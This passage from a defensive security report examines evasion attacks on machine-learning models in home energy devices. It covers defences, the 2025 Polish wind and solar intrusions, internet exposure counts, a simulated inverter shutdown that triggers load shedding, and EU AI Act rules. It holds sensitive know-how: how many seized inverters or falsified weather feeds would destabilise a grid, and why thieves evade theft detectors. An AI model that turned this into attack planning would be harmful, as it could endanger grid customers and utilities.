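However the attacker alters f, the forecast the battery uses can't move by more than 2w. Suppose b is 2.4 kW and w is 0.3 kW. An attack that lowers f to 1.9 kW then gives the battery a forecast of 2.1 kW, and it correctly waits. The protection is incomplete, because if b were 2.2 kW, the lower limit would be 1.9 kW and the same attack would make the battery charge. To shift the median beyond the range of the honest values, the attacker would have to falsify that hour on at least four of the seven days.

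This rule costs money when a household does something unusual. If the family is away and the model correctly forecasts 0.5 kW, the rule raises the forecast to 2.1 kW. The battery then does not charge during a cheap hour when it could have stored 3 kWh, and the owner loses €0.60. A fallback may cost nothing in other cases, such as the Zapopan box, where repeating the previous day's values was more accurate than the neural network.

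A fallback also makes an imperfect detector more useful. If the device switches to the simple forecast when an alarm sounds, a false alarm makes one prediction slightly worse and nobody has to investigate it, so one false alarm a day is tolerable. An attacker could set off alarms deliberately, but would cause no more than the fallback's ordinary error, as long as the fallback's own data are reliable.

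Very tight limits are hard to justify for a single household. If a limit cut a household's savings from 8.3% to 3.2% of its bill, as reduced flexibility did for the factories Kortmann and Cramer studied, it would cost the household €5.10 a month on a monthly bill of €100. Even if an attack wiped out all the savings of a household without the limit and none of the savings of a household with it, the limit would save money only if the attack were under way more than 60% of the time. A grid operator may still want limits, because thousands of batteries acting together can cause harm that doesn't appear on any one owner's bill.

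### How the defences compare

The memory and delay figures come from different machines, so they show rough scale only.

| Defence | Attacker it can stop | Memory on the device | Added delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvScan | Someone who sends calculated inputs but can't touch the hardware | 10 KB per trace, plus templates | 1.6 ms | Bench tests on two chips, with image and speech models |
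| Compact microgrid detector | Someone who falsifies meter readings, especially with little knowledge of the detector | 1.35 MB | 0.9 s on a computer | Simulation |
| Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs | Someone who tunes changes to the whole series | Little beyond the forecaster | At least two more forecasts | Tests on recorded energy data |
| Detection and repair at a local centre | Someone who falsifies readings on their way to the centre | None | 8 ms on average, 14.5 ms at worst | Tests on recorded energy data |
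| Residual test, including values that are too low | Someone whose forged readings disagree or lack normal noise | Very little | Negligible | Simulated transmission grids |
| Median of three feeds | An intruder at one independent feed | A few numbers | Waiting for a second feed | Proof |
| Signatures, secure boot and protected execution | An intruder on the link or in the device's other software | 39 KB for decrypted layers in the test | 0.83 ms, plus 230 ms for a proof | Bench test on one chip, with an image model |
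| Action limits and fallback | Anyone who can alter inputs but not the protected limits; reduces the harm only | A few numbers | None for a cap; 30 minutes to full power with the ramp limit above | Arithmetic |

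## Field observations: intrusions and exposed devices

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations or on test benches. Real intrusions show what attackers did once they had access to energy equipment.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

Attacks on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, attributes them all to the same attacker in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026.

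The attacker broke into the substations that connect the farms to the grid and disabled the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and control the farms. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the attacker also had enough access to interrupt generation, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. CERT Polska considers the aim purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

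In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate faults. The attacker had enough access to switch off fault detection, so did not need to work out which false readings would make a learned detector miss a fault.

CERT Polska mentions no trained model or forecast in its account of the farms. If a grid operator's forecasting model used live readings from the farms, it would have lost them as a side effect of the destruction. The load forecaster in Xu and Teng's simulation similarly lost its weather data.

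In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* put the number of affected grid connection points at more than 30 and added a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, to the known targets. The attacker stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system. Staff restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

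Contractors were working at the plant that day, so the company assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the event "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. By then the staff had reset the controllers to get the plant running again, which erased the controllers' logs. The analysis took more than three months.

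The attacker in the Polish intrusion could already command the devices. The table of realistic attackers in the section on threat models does not include attackers with that ability.

### What the exposure counts show

In October 2026, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the security company Modat published a count of energy systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Modat's *To See the Wind and the Sun* counts 8,547 at wind farms and solar parks in 35 countries in and around the EU. *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 7,942 of them are at solar parks. Spain has 2,766, Greece 1,860, Italy 753 and Germany 672. *Kwetsbaarheid wind- en zonneparken Nederland bloot* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that just over 140 of the wind and solar systems are in the Netherlands.

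The researchers call their figures a lower bound because they counted only systems they could link to a commercial plant (Casey, 2026, *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*). The security company Forescout had earlier counted nearly 35,000 solar devices worldwide, 76% of them in Europe, according to TechRadar's *35,000 solar PV devices hit by dozens of vulnerabilities and weaknesses*. That is about 26,600 European devices, more than three times Modat's figure. Modat's stricter inclusion rule probably explains much of the difference.

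An exposed system is one that responds to connections from anyone on the internet. Some systems on Modat's list show only a login page, which may be protected by a strong password, but the control page of one wind turbine offered a Stop button to anyone with a browser. The count can't be converted into megawatts at risk, because a "system" can be anything from a single solar panel to the software that runs a whole park. The list also doesn't show whether anyone has broken into a system or whether it runs a trained model.

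The Polish attack shows that exposure matters, since every affected farm had a remote-access device that faced the internet. But a system can also be vulnerable without appearing in an internet scan. The attacker entered the second heat and power plant through a controller that CERT Polska found was not exposed to the internet. The attacker had reached the controller from a wind farm, over a private network that served both sites.

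Exposure makes evasion easier, because an intruder in a gateway or data logger may be able to alter the readings that pass through it. But an intruder who finds a Stop button can also disrupt the device directly, and so has less need to mislead a forecasting model.

### What an attacker could do with seized inverters

Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, simulated an attacker who already controls many rooftop solar inverters and switches them off together. They used market data from October 2023 to September 2024 for an unnamed Australian state.

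The Australian grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. At 48.75 Hz, automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers, beginning with 15% of the load. The speed of the fall depends on the shortfall and on the grid's inertia, which is the energy stored in its rotating machines:

rate of change of frequency = (50/2) × ΔP / K

Here ΔP is the imbalance between generation and load in megawatts (negative in a shortfall), and K is the inertia in megawatt-seconds.

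At 11 a.m. on 9 December 2023, the state was using 2.67 GW, of which rooftop solar supplied 1.93 GW. The grid had only 0.22 GW of reserve that could raise the frequency, because the operator sizes the reserve for accidents such as the failure of a large power station. In the simulation, the attacker switches off 0.24 GW of solar, about an eighth of rooftop output. If only the generators' inertia of 6,400 MW·s is counted, the frequency starts to fall at 25 × 240 / 6,400 ≈ 0.94 Hz per second. The reserve slows the fall but can't cover the whole loss, and load shedding begins after 4.4 seconds. In Hui and colleagues' other cases, with losses of 0.20 to 0.24 GW, load shedding begins within 8.5 seconds.

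In March 2021, a bank of cloud moved across Western Australia and cut rooftop solar output by about 300 MW within a few minutes. The loss was larger than in the simulated attacks, but the frequency fell only to 49.5 Hz, probably because the loss was gradual enough for other generators to respond.

If each roof produces 4 kW, an attacker needs 60,000 homes to remove 240 MW. An evasion attack using a false temperature feed would have to reach 800,000 homes with batteries to add 240 MW of demand, at the rate in the earlier fleet example. An attacker who controlled the batteries directly would need only 80,000, because all of them would respond, not just the one in ten whose forecast was near the threshold. The false feed would also act more slowly unless all the controllers made their decisions at the same time.

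Hui and colleagues stress that the attack works only with careful planning. The attacker has to strike when the grid is weak, although the researchers could predict such moments accurately from weather and public market data. Coordinating thousands of seized inverters in secret is difficult, and the attack can't easily be repeated because the operator will disconnect the inverters once it notices. The simulation also depends on an estimate of the inertia in customers' machines, which is hard to measure.

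The state's grid is also small. Hui and colleagues cite a reserve of 4,500 MW for the European network, nearly 19 times the loss in the example. This helps explain why CERT Polska could be confident that losing 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

### Why would an attacker choose evasion?

None of these events was an evasion attack on an energy model in service. A demonstration in the Netherlands came closer. In June 2025, the research organisation TNO (2025) staged an attack on one of its own wind turbines and tried to hide it with false sensor data. As in many evasion attacks, the aim was to get false readings past a detector. Detection algorithms from TNO and the software company Jungle AI caught the attack. TNO held the demonstration to show energy and security professionals why they should work together.

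Field cases may be lacking because attackers with access to a device have simpler options. The Polish attack fits this explanation well, and so does a Dutch government inspection cited by Hui and colleagues. None of the nine solar inverters inspected met the cybersecurity requirements, and intruders could hack or remotely disable them.

Another explanation is that few trained models control anything yet. Forecasting models have run on small devices mainly in trials, and appliance recognition mostly supplies information to an app. Arc detectors are the main exception, since they cut the power automatically. If the shortage of models is the main reason, evasion should become more attractive as makers install more of them, but if the main reason is that intruders have simpler options, it will stay unattractive to them until makers secure their devices better.

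Evasion attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. At the second Polish plant, a turbine stopped and the company still blamed a contractor. A slightly low forecast on a cold evening would be much harder to notice. But the lack of reported attacks isn't evidence that they went unrecognised, because there would also be no reports if none had happened.

A utility could check, though, if the devices kept their inputs. Suppose a false temperature lowers each home's load forecast by 0.08 kW, as in the linear battery model, and the forecasts are normally off by 0.211 kW, as in Komin and Boiko's household system. In one home, the average error would stand out from chance only after about 63 attacked hours:

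(3 × 0.211 / 0.08)² ≈ 63

This uses the common rule that a shift should be three times its standard error. If the errors in different homes are independent, a utility that compares 63 homes could detect the same shift in a single hour. But an unexpected cold spell would also push all the errors the same way, so the utility would have to compare the temperatures the devices received with records from an independent weather station.

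Storing the evidence would take little memory. Hourly values for temperature, load and forecast, at two bytes each, total about 53 KB a year. But the household would have to share the records, and an intruder who controlled the device could delete them, as the Polish attacker did with logs at every farm.

The argument that attackers have simpler options than evasion applies only to those who can already command the devices. An intruder at a weather service may have no access to any battery, in which case altering the temperature feed is the only way to influence all of them. The batteries stay under their owners' control, so an operator looking for hijacked devices would find none. However, the intruder still has to break into the weather service, and if the batteries accept any temperature, a crude false value will work without careful calculation.

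A householder who wants a lower bill has even less use for seizing devices. Breaking the meter would bring a technician to the house, and the thief wants the utility to believe the readings. If the utility uses a learned theft detector, the thief has to get past it. The makers of fraudulent web pages in NIST's example faced the same obstacle. Evasion is therefore more likely to appear in energy theft than in sabotage, although a thief can also steal electricity without tampering with the readings.

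### Would the law bring such an attack to light?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, including against inputs designed to make a model err. Article 73 requires the providers of such systems to report serious incidents. Few models on home energy devices are likely to be classed as high-risk.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so a manufacturer that wants to show its forecaster is robust has no official European standard to test it against.

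For critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, and excludes those that only optimise performance or offer convenience. This almost certainly leaves out a home battery's load forecaster, whose purpose is to save money. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the system's user must be an organisation its government has designated as a critical entity, which a household is not.

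In the examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the European Commission places energy demand forecasts outside the high-risk class because other systems handle the core safety functions. It even excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, while acknowledging that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Chen and colleagues' simulation of the Swiss grid gives reason to question these exclusions. Load shedding, one of those separate safety functions, protected the simulated grid after a false forecast by cutting off customers.

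The Commission's examples are less clear about detectors. In one, a system that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. In another, anomaly detection is not high-risk when a human operator checks the results. The Commission also excludes tools used only for cybersecurity, and that exclusion might cover a detector of forged meter readings.

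The table gives an interpretation of how these rules apply to some of the models discussed earlier. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Model | Likely status | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster in a home battery | Not high-risk | – |
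| Demand forecaster at a grid operator | Not high-risk | – |
| Theft detector at a utility | Probably not high-risk, as it protects revenue | – |
| Anomaly detector supporting decisions on grid stability at a critical entity | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Arc detector in a solar inverter | Possibly high-risk, as it prevents fires | 2 August 2028 |

The arc detector's status depends on whether the inverter falls under one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs an assessment by an outside body. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and that those used by public authorities have a later deadline of August 2030.

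A solar industry representative quoted in PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’* expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to place many new responsibilities on makers of home solar systems. Better device security would make it harder to tamper with readings inside the home, but it wouldn't stop an owner from warming a thermometer or an intruder from corrupting a weather service.

A duty to report incidents also has little effect until somebody suspects one. CERT Polska concluded from the second plant that companies should report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks. A stopped turbine is easy to recognise as a failure, but load forecasts are wrong every day, so a utility would first have to decide what size or pattern of error is unusual enough to report.
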